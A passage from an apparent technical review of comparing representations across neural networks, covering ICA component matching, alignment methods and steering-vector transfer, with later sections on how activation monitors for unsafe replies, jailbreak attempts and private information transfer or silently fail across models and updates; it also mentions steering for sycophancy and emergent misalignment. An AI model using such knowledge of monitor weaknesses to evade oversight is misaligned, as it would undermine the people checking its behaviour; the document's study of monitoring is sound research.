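Any two axes correlate to some degree, so Li and colleagues tested which correlations were too strong to be due to chance. They used the 118 most reproducible components in each of English, Japanese and Chinese, taken from the repeated ICA runs described earlier. In English, 118 components had passed their reliability threshold, but only 64 had in Japanese, so the Japanese set includes 54 components that missed the threshold.

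Li and colleagues took their test from neuroscience, where researchers use it to find components that several people's brain scans share. For every pair of components from different languages, it calculates the probability of a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if the two sets of scores were independent. With 118 components in each of three languages, there are 41,772 pairs, and about 418 would pass a 1% threshold by chance, so Li and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They used a strict correction to decide whether a group of matching components existed and a milder one to decide which other components belonged to it.

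| Languages in the group | Groups | Components |
|---|---|---|
| English, Japanese and Chinese | 26 | 78 |
| Japanese and Chinese | 10 | 20 |
| English and Japanese | 7 | 14 |
| English and Chinese | 4 | 8 |
| No counterpart | – | 234 |

About a third of the 354 components had a counterpart in at least one other language, and 26 of the 118 English components (22%) had one in both Japanese and Chinese. Li and colleagues infer that Japanese and Chinese have more in common with each other than either has with English, but the evidence is weak because the counts are close. Japanese and Chinese share 36 components, English and Japanese share 33, and English and Chinese share 30, including those shared by all three languages.

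The matched components cover similar topics but are not exact translations. The top words of one English component are "boat", "sail" and "buoy". Its Japanese counterpart has words for the fishing industry, fishermen and whaling, and the Chinese one has words for fishermen, a sampan and whaling. With thousands of word pairs, even a correlation of 0.1 would be highly significant, so a significant correlation does not mean two components are interchangeable.

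Li and colleagues also asked five people who knew all three languages whether the matched axes were similar enough. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364 and conclude that the axes agree fairly well with human judgement. But kappa measures how much the judges agreed with each other, not how often they judged the axes similar. The chance agreement of 0.531 is the sum of the squared shares of "yes" and "no" answers, so one answer must have made up about 62% of the total, but this doesn't tell us whether it was "yes" or "no".

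These tests give a lower estimate of universality than the heatmaps do. There is some reason to think the true overlap is larger than they indicate, because a component that ICA does not recover reliably in Japanese can't be expected to match an English one, and the tests miss components that correspond only weakly.

### Recurring dimensions in 162 vision models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, using a method other than ICA. They studied which properties recur across 162 models and whether the models' design affects this, using 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories.

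For each model, they took the embeddings from the second-to-last layer and calculated the similarity of every pair of images, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with distance. They then used symmetric nonnegative matrix factorization to give each image i a list of 50 nonnegative numbers, h_i1 to h_i50, such that

similarity of images i and j ≈ h_i1 h_j1 + h_i2 h_j2 + … + h_i50 h_j50.

Each of the 50 positions is a dimension. Two images are similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. A rotation would usually make some values negative, so requiring nonnegative values helps fix the axes. ICA uses non-Gaussianity to do this. Unlike ICA, the approach depends on distances between embeddings, so stretching the embeddings can change the dimensions.

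Mahner and colleagues matched the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model by squared cosine similarity. Because lists of nonnegative numbers always look somewhat alike, they also shuffled the images 1,000 times and redid the matching each time. They then adjusted each similarity s to (s − a)/(1 − a), where a is the value that only 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, or to zero if s was below a. For example, if a is 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 becomes 0.44. A dimension's universality is the average of its adjusted similarities across the other 161 models.

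Universality ranged from almost zero to 0.54 and averaged 0.20. The median agreement between repeated factorizations of the same model was 0.84, so even the most universal dimension varied considerably between models. The average was still well above the scores for random noise and for the images' pixels, both 0.03.

People could usually interpret the dimensions that recurred most often. Participants looked at the 64 images with the highest values on a dimension and said whether they shared a meaning, a visual appearance, both or neither, and the majority answer became the dimension's label. The label was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the images shared a meaning, such as animals or food, sometimes along with a similar appearance. However, a dimension's universality had almost no relationship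 with how much it contributed to the model's similarities, so the less interpretable, idiosyncratic dimensions were just as important to the model's geometry.

Dimensions from untrained networks matched each other with an average of 0.22, about as well as those from trained models did, but they hardly matched the trained models' dimensions (0.05). The photographs and the structure of the networks can evidently produce common dimensions without learning. Finding similar dimensions in different models is therefore not enough to show that the models have learned the same concepts, and a comparison of ICA axes should include untrained networks as a control.

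### Does the model's design matter?

Mahner and colleagues compared architectures using 64 models trained to classify the same ImageNet images. They found no significant difference in universality among convolutional networks, transformers and two other types. Universality was also unrelated to a model's size or its accuracy on ImageNet.

The training objective had a clearer effect. Among 23 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks, the type of task explained about 60% of the variation in universality. Object classification produced the most universal dimensions, and removing noise from images produced the least universal ones. Universality was low in all of these networks, averaging 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the type of task. In another comparison, self-supervised models that learned to distinguish images from one another had more universal dimensions than models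 with other objectives. The difference was large but, with only ten models, not significant after correction.

Six models trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection were not detectably more universal than six similar models trained on ImageNet-1K. Seven image-and-text models with the same architecture but different web datasets also had unusually similar universality scores. Narrow training data lowered the score to 0.06 for a model trained only on faces, compared with about 0.10 for otherwise similar models trained on varied objects.

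The paper concludes that no single design choice accounts for universality, which is reasonable, although several comparisons are too small to rule out moderate effects. The results for denoising and faces also suggest that models need a broad enough task or dataset to develop the common dimensions. Transferring a concept between general-purpose image models is therefore probably more likely to work than transferring one when working with images from a specialized scanner.

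### Shared neurons or only a shared space?

None of these comparisons requires the models' raw coordinates to match, because the analysis computes new axes. Other studies have tested whether the raw coordinates, or neurons, also recur. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared separately trained networks by matching neurons one to one, one to many and many to many. It concludes that the networks learned common low-dimensional subspaces but different basis vectors within them, although some individual features recurred reliably.

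In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), Khosla and Williams asked whether networks learn the same space with randomly rotated axes (an arbitrary basis) or whether individual neurons in different networks come to respond to the same inputs (a convergent basis). To compare networks of different widths, their method lets a neuron divide its weight among several partners. They found that neurons in deep layers aligned better than chance, even across architectures and training datasets. This is consistent with Li and Ni's near-zero correlations between coordinates with the same number, because Khosla and Williams looked for the best partners before comparing neurons.

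Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extend the question to the brain. They point out that many popular comparison methods consider only the geometry of a whole population of neurons and ignore what each neuron responds to. According to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), related work by Khosla and others found that the raw axes of vision and hearing networks, and of the corresponding brain areas, align better with each other than randomly rotated axes do. For language models, the 2026 paper itself finds that raw coordinates contain information that a rotation would destroy, but that some rotation of them always aligns better than the raw coordinates do.

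*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that such agreement arises because a hard task leaves so few efficient solutions that networks which solve it must share individual axes. The networks that learned modular addition are a possible counterexample, since they performed equally well with different circular arrangements of the numbers. The theory may still hold for harder tasks, but it would need a threshold for how hard a task must be.

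The most useful part of this research for ICA is its control, which compares raw axes with randomly rotated ones. This separates agreement between individual axes from agreement between the spaces as a whole. The heatmap studies compare ICA with PCA instead. They show that ICA's axes match better than PCA's, but they don't show how well arbitrary axes would match.

### What a different architecture changes

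The width of the narrower embedding limits how many components can match one-to-one. ICA can return at most 368 components from RegNetY-200MF and 768 from ViT-Base, so at least 400 of the 768 would have no partner. Using PCA to reduce both embeddings to the same number of dimensions would equalize the number of components, but the dimensions it drops may contain different information in each model.

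A concept can also occupy one component in one model and several in another. Suppose a wide model has separate, uncorrelated components for cars and boats, and a narrow model has a single vehicle component equal to (cars + boats)/√2. The vehicle component correlates at 0.71 with both the car and boat components, but one-to-one matching pairs it with only one of them and leaves the other without its true counterpart. If the narrow model merges four such components equally, each correlation is only 0.5, although the four together predict the merged component perfectly.

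Predicting a component from all the components of the other model can reveal such cases. If the prediction is good but the best single match is weak, the concept is probably split across several components. If the prediction is also poor, the other model may not represent the concept linearly. In the reverse direction, the vehicle component predicts only half of the variance in the car component, because the narrow model has lost the distinction between cars and boats, which no choice of axes can restore.

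Mahner and colleagues considered a similar approach, in which several dimensions of one model together approximate a dimension of another. They decided against it for their main analysis because a good approximation could reflect either a true split or several loosely related dimensions. They also tried matching each dimension to its best counterpart in the other set, but this left 43% of that set's dimensions unmatched and matched others several times. One-to-one matching prevents these repeated matches but may count a concept split across several dimensions as a partial failure.

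Layers do not correspond either. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26, and there is no reason to expect the sixth layer of one to perform the same function as the thirteenth of the other. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis at three earlier depths and found that the universal dimensions became more semantic towards the end of the network. Comparing an early layer with a late one could therefore make two models look more different than they are. An analyst can compare every pair of layers and keep the best match, but the best of 312 pairs can match well by chance, so the chance baseline has to use the same search.

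Language models are harder to compare because they may split text into different tokens and use different context for each one. BERT represents each word using the whole sentence, but GPT-2 uses only the text up to that word, so its representation of the fourth "bank" in Liu and Han's example couldn't reflect the clues that came later. Both models could therefore have a river component and still give "bank" different scores in the phrase "the bank of the river". Comparing the models at the end of the phrase, where both have processed all of it, would remove this difference in context.

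## How can a concept direction in one model be compared with one in another?

The cosine similarity between two concept directions can't be computed if their models have different widths. Even if the widths are equal, it usually means little, because each model has its own raw coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's embeddings. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, but probes trained on one performed at chance level on the other. Components can't be matched by number either, because ICA returns them in an arbitrary order.

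A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's coordinates, so directions in the two models can be compared directly, but raw cosines can still mislead. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in a base model with the same direction in models trained from it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were sampled, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. Tsatsos therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring angles.

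### Comparing scores instead of coordinates

The alternative is to compare the scores that the two models' directions give to the same inputs.

1. Choose inputs that both models can process, and decide which layer and token position to use in each. Set some inputs aside for testing.
2. Run all the inputs through both models and subtract each model's average embedding.
3. Compute the concept's score for every input in the first model.
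4. On the fitting inputs, fit a map between the two sets of embeddings or match their ICA components.
5. Use the result to find the concept's reading and writing directions in the second model.
6. On the test inputs, compare the scores from the new reading direction with the original scores.
7. Add the new writing direction to the second model's embeddings and check whether its output changes as the first model's does.

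Step 5 needs two rules, because reading and writing directions transform differently. Let s be the concept's score in the first model, scaled to variance 1. Let x′ be the second model's centred embedding of the same input and C′ the covariance matrix of these embeddings. The second model's directions are

d′ = E[s x′] and r′ = C′⁻¹d′.

The writing direction d′ is the average change in the second embedding when s rises by one. The reading direction r′ gives the best linear prediction of s from x′. If a matrix relates the two sets of embeddings exactly, these formulas agree with the transformation laws for retrained models. They also work when the embeddings have different widths or are related only approximately.

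We can check this with the toy model. Suppose royalty a and gender b are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the second copy stores each word at (2a + b, b). Averaging the product of a and the embedding gives the writing direction (2, 0). The covariance matrix has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying its inverse by (2, 0) gives the reading direction (0.5, −0.5). Both directions match the earlier table.

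The writing direction also picks up any other property that correlates with s. ICA makes its components uncorrelated on the data used to fit them, but fitting a direction to labelled examples does not separate it from correlated properties. If the harmful prompts in a training set are longer than the harmless ones, d′ will also partly reflect prompt length.

Testing on new inputs is essential because a flexible map can match the inputs used to fit it even if the two models are unrelated. With 768 dimensions, for example, an unrestricted matrix can match up to 768 linearly independent inputs exactly. Fitting the same kind of map to shuffled pairs shows how much agreement to expect by chance.

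### What each alignment tool needs

Step 4 allows a choice of tools, which differ in the data they need and in the differences between models that they can undo.

| Tool | What it needs | Differences it can undo | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Many paired inputs | Any linear map, including a change of width | A map |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Paired inputs and, in its basic form, equal widths | Rotations and reflections | A map that preserves distances |
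| Canonical correlation | Many paired inputs | Any invertible linear map in either model | Pairs of directions, ranked by correlation |
| Relative representations | The same anchor inputs in both models | Rotations, changes of overall scale and width | A list of similarities for each input |
| ICA matching | An ICA fit for each model, and paired inputs for matching | Any invertible linear map in either model | Pairs of components |
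| Joint dictionary | Training on paired embeddings from all the models | Whatever the dictionary learns to undo | Shared features, with a writing direction in each model |

Least squares chooses the matrix M that minimizes the average of ‖x′ − Mx‖². For two 768-dimensional models, this means fitting 589,824 numbers, while Procrustes has only 294,528 free angles. The Procrustes solution is M = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of E[x′xᵀ]. If least squares does hardly any better than Procrustes on test inputs, the spaces differ mainly by a rotation. *DuoJEPA* (2026) reports this for embeddings of different kinds of data from separately trained models, with shuffled pairs as a control.

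Canonical correlation analysis whitens both models' embeddings and finds the pairs of directions whose scores correlate most. It is good at measuring how much two models share but poor at finding concepts. If an invertible matrix relates the embeddings exactly, every direction in one model has a partner in the other with a correlation of 1, so the correlations can't distinguish one set of axes from another.

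In 2023, Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations, which describe each input by a list of its similarities to a fixed set of anchor inputs. Lists from two models have the same length and the same anchor in each position, so they can be compared without fitting a map between the models. The list does not contain a direction that one could add to an embedding, so the method suits monitoring better than steering.

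A joint dictionary uses one set of features to reconstruct the embeddings of several models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a dictionary of 131,072 features for a Llama and a Qwen model. Its features correspond by design, so they don't need to be matched afterward, but this also makes them weaker evidence that the models share a concept. Training may merge two concepts that only tend to occur together, whereas ICA fits each model without any information about the other.

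Mapping every model directly to every other takes 90 maps for ten models, one for each ordered pair. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead gives each model one map into a shared space and one map out. Layers must also be matched, and *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) lets several layers of one model correspond to several of another. The second paper also applies the probe unchanged to translated embeddings, which for a linear map gives the same scores as translating the reading direction.

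### What survives a change of coordinates

As in the toy model, a rotation preserves distances and angles, but a general invertible matrix does not. Cain also measured how the distortion grows with a matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch. In an image classifier, the cosine similarities stayed the same at a condition number of 1, but at 20, 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour.

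Some quantities survive any invertible matrix:

- a concept's scores, if its reading direction changes with the coordinates
- the inner product of a reading direction and a writing direction
- the accuracy of the best linear probe, if nothing in its training penalizes large weights
- canonical correlations
- inner products between whitened embeddings

Cain recommends either using such quantities or fixing the coordinates, for example by whitening. Cain also mentions centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs. Rotations and changes of overall scale don't affect CKA in its standard linear form, but stretching the space by different amounts in different directions can change it, just as it can change angles and distances.

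Whitened coordinates depend on the inputs as well as the model. The same two embeddings will have a different inner product if they are whitened on computer code instead of news articles, so it is worth repeating a comparison on other inputs. Mahner and colleagues did this with photographs of objects in cluttered scenes. They ranked vision models again by how universal their dimensions were, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the original.

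### Agreeing on signs

ICA does not fix signs, so a shared component can have opposite signs in two models. With two models, the analyst flips one component if the matched scores are negatively correlated. With several models, weak correlations may lead to conflicting choices about which components to flip.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, resolved a similar sign ambiguity by consensus. For each of 33 kinds of fact, such as native languages and manufacturers, Vicidomini found the main direction in which a model's embeddings of true and false statements differ, but this did not determine the direction's sign. To choose the signs, Vicidomini computed the leading eigenvector of the matrix of cosines between the 33 directions and flipped each direction whose entry in that eigenvector was negative.

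An analyst could use the same method for one ICA component matched across many models, with correlations between scores instead of cosines. Suppose models A and B have a correlation of 0.8, A and C −0.7, and B and C −0.6. Flipping C makes all three positive. If the correlations were 0.5, −0.4 and 0.4, no set of flips would make them all positive, because flipping a component changes two signs and the product of the three stays negative. This conflict can't occur when all three correlations are measured on the same inputs and are larger than 0.5 in size, so it is a sign that at least one match is weak.

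Vicidomini reports that the share of triples with a conflict ranged from 2% to 31% across 14 language models. The signs are also unreliable when the two largest eigenvalues are close, because small errors can then change the leading eigenvector. An earlier attempt used one direction fitted to all the facts as the reference. It failed because in one Qwen model that direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction for continents, so a single category determined the signs of all the others.

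With the signs fixed, Vicidomini compared the models' tables of cosines, which requires no alignment. The correlation was positive for all 91 pairs of models and averaged 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise and excluding facts the models did not know. The directions evidently have similar arrangements across models, but the test relies on angles, so it could miss agreement between models that differ by a stretch.

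### Monitors that work in another model

Bakker and Louizos tested relative representations by training probes on one language model and applying them unchanged to another. They joined the embeddings from all layers into one vector and measured its angle to each of 300 or 600 anchors, which avoided having to match layers between the models. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one (50% for guessing).

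| What the probe predicts | Own probe, raw embeddings | Own probe, anchors | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU | 94.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 89.4% | 89.1% | 73.1% |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 96.5% | 94.9% | 86.4% |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 88.6% | 87.5% | 83.6% |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 77.9% | 81.8% | 78.0% |

These are strong results for probes trained without labels from the new model, but the averages include some complete failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe for correct mathematical solutions scored 52.4%, while a probe trained on that model reached about 78.5%. The model represented the information, but the transferred probe could not extract it. A user without labelled examples would not have known that the transfer had failed.

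Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that two models need to match only on the directions that a set of probes uses. They trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B, then used unlabelled text to map Mistral-7B's embeddings onto the subspace those probes use. The transferred probes reached an AUC of 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity. For attempts to bypass a model's safety training, the AUC fell from 0.97 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.67 in Mistral-7B. When the target was a randomly initialized model, the AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.63.

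Lee and Kondor also tested concepts outside the set of probes. In a test with eight probes, a least-squares map between the full embeddings transferred a probe for privacy violations to Mistral with an AUC of 0.93, while the map between subspaces gave 0.68. They count this against the full map, because that map gives no sign that the concept lies outside the tested set. This is a fair concern for certification, but the full map still produced the better monitor in this test.

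### Steering a second model

A steering vector is a writing direction that someone adds to a model's embeddings to change its behaviour. Researchers have moved such vectors between models with simple maps:

- *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a matrix and a shift to transfer vectors that change the language of the response between Gemma 2 2B and 9B.
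- *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used the same kind of map to steer large models with vectors from smaller ones.
- *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports transferring a vector for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, from Llama to Qwen through the joint dictionary.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that needs no input text. It fits a least-squares map between the two models' output vectors, which turn the final embedding into a score for each token. Steering vectors mapped from the 1B and 3B models into Llama 3 8B had similar effects to the originals in most cases. However, the map is fitted on reading directions (the output vectors) and then applied to writing directions (the steering vectors). The same matrix is right for both only if it is close to a rotation, possibly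 with a change of scale, so the method's success suggests that these related models have similar geometry.

Facts can also transfer between models trained on different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted a rotation to embeddings at the ends of news sentences, then used it without refitting to insert an English model's embedding of a country into the middle of a prompt in a French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese model. The second model's prediction shifted towards the capital of the inserted country. Embeddings inserted without the rotation sometimes had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the rotation was not specific to one task, but the main results come from the layers where it beat the controls by the most, so they probably overstate the size of the effect.

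Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output, so steering experiments need control vectors of the same length as the steering vector. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets a useful standard by comparing each vector with a random one, one perpendicular to it, and one from the wrong layer or source model. The vector's effect counts as specific only if every control produces less than half that effect.

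### Translating embeddings without paired texts

All these methods use inputs or tokens that both models share. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that embeddings can be translated between models without them. Its method, vec2vec, starts with embeddings of one million texts from one model and a million different texts from another. It trains small networks to translate each model's embeddings into and out of a shared space. The loss rewards translations that another network can't distinguish from real embeddings. It also penalizes changes to an embedding when it is translated to the other model's space and back, and changes to the similarities between texts after translation.

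Jha and colleagues tested the method on 20 ordered pairs of text-embedding models. Depending on the pair, 82% to 100% of translations were closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. Optimal transport, one of the baselines, pairs up two sets of embeddings so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Each table cell gives the average cosine similarity to the correct embedding, followed by the share of texts identified.

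| Translation | No translation | Optimal transport | vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5 | 0.03, 0% | 0.83, 0% | 0.83, 84% |
| GTE to Stella | 0.56, 100% | 0.71, 100% | 0.89, 100% |

In the first row, optimal transport has the same cosine similarity as vec2vec but identifies almost no texts. E5 probably gives even unrelated texts similar embeddings, which makes a high cosine easy to achieve. In the second row, the embeddings matched before any translation. This happened in six of the 20 pairs, all among three models built on BERT. These models probably inherited much of their coordinates from the same pretrained network, so only the other 14 pairs test how well a method translates.

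Performance also depends on the kind of text. The translator from GTR to E5, trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, identified 53% of tweets but only 1% of medical records. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) achieved similar or better results with a linear map close to a rotation. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters, then pairs clusters across the models so that the similarities between clusters in one model match those in the other as closely as possible. It uses the paired clusters as anchors to find texts with roughly corresponding meanings, fits a rotation to those texts, and refines it repeatedly. The method needs 60,000 texts and runs on an ordinary processor. Like ICA, it would fail on a perfectly round cloud of embeddings.

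### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on the same geometry because they all learn about the same world. Two inputs would then be about equally similar in every model. Jha and colleagues presented vec2vec as support for a strong form of the hypothesis, which adds that one can learn to translate between the models without paired data.

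Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two sources of inflated agreement. Some similarity measures give higher scores to wider models even when the models are unrelated, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. After correcting for both, the paper found little evidence that overall geometry converges, though inputs that are close neighbours in one model still tend to be close neighbours in another.

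*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. It separately measures which inputs are related and how far apart they are, both locally and globally. Models agreed on both close neighbours and a network of links connecting the whole set of inputs, but agreed much less on distances. Vec2vec's success is consistent with this, because identifying a text only requires the correct embedding to be the nearest.

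Even if two models converged to identical distances between embeddings, their axes could still differ by a rotation, which ICA can't resolve if the embeddings are Gaussian. If one model's embeddings are a stretched version of the other's, the two models can share all their ICA components even though their distances differ. Similar geometry and shared components therefore need separate tests.

### Same subspace, same component or same causal role?

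The statement that two models share a concept can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that the two models share a subspace, meaning that a linear combination of the second model's coordinates predicts the concept's scores in the first. The claim is supported if the prediction is more accurate on test inputs than predictions from shuffled pairs or an untrained model. Transferred linear probes also support it, but they don't show whether the concept has its own axis, since the prediction may combine dozens of components.

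To claim that two models share a component, an analyst has to show that a single ICA component in the second model gives nearly the same scores as one in the first. The match should be much closer than with randomly rotated axes, and both components should recur when ICA is refitted. The steering experiments don't test this, because a vector can combine several components and still steer a model successfully.

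Showing that two directions have the same causal role requires intervening in both models. Adding the writing direction should change both models' outputs in the same way, removing the component should have the opposite effect, and adding control vectors of the same length should have a much smaller effect. Matching scores are not enough to show a shared causal role, because a model can represent a property that its later layers don't use.

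### A monitor and its successor

A company might detect harmful requests with a probe trained on one model, then replace that model with a further-trained version. Tsatsos tested this situation with four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from the larger DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos trained the probes on 450 prompts from XSTest, in which safe requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" contain the same alarming words as unsafe ones.

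Further training rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC of the unchanged probes, initially 0.88 to 0.93, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A rotation of 35 degrees is small in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly 90 degrees apart. If the two classes form equal round Gaussian clouds, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies the distance between their average scores by cos θ. A 30-degree rotation multiplies it by 0.87, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to about 0.90. The probes on the reasoning models did slightly better than this estimate, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

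How well a monitor survives a model update depends heavily on what it detects. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two models after 12 kinds of update. Storing the weights at lower precision rarely mattered, but after fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUC. Across all updates, 57% of probes for private information had losses this large, compared with 8% of those trained on XSTest. The two studies therefore agree about XSTest, but Tsatsos's result does not justify confidence in monitors for private information.

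In a sample of cases, probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so linear probes could still extract the information. Duan then used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated embeddings back to the original ones, and applied the old probes to the mapped embeddings. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, whereas random rotations and shuffled pairs made performance worse. A case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the loss, which is a lenient criterion, but the probes for private information and harmfulness returned almost to their original AUC.

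This is good evidence for a shared subspace, which is enough for a monitor. To claim that the successor has the same harmfulness component, the company would have to fit ICA to both models and find a one-to-one match, which neither study did. Editing the embeddings to suppress harmful behaviour would require evidence from an intervention, and Tsatsos ran no causal tests. The probes also respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, they flagged 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

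The company should therefore check its alarm threshold even if the AUC has not changed. In the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other set. If the company instead trains the successor from scratch, the old probe will probably perform at chance until the company fits a map. It can fit the map without labels, but it will still need some labelled requests to set the threshold and to check whether the transfer has failed, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B.
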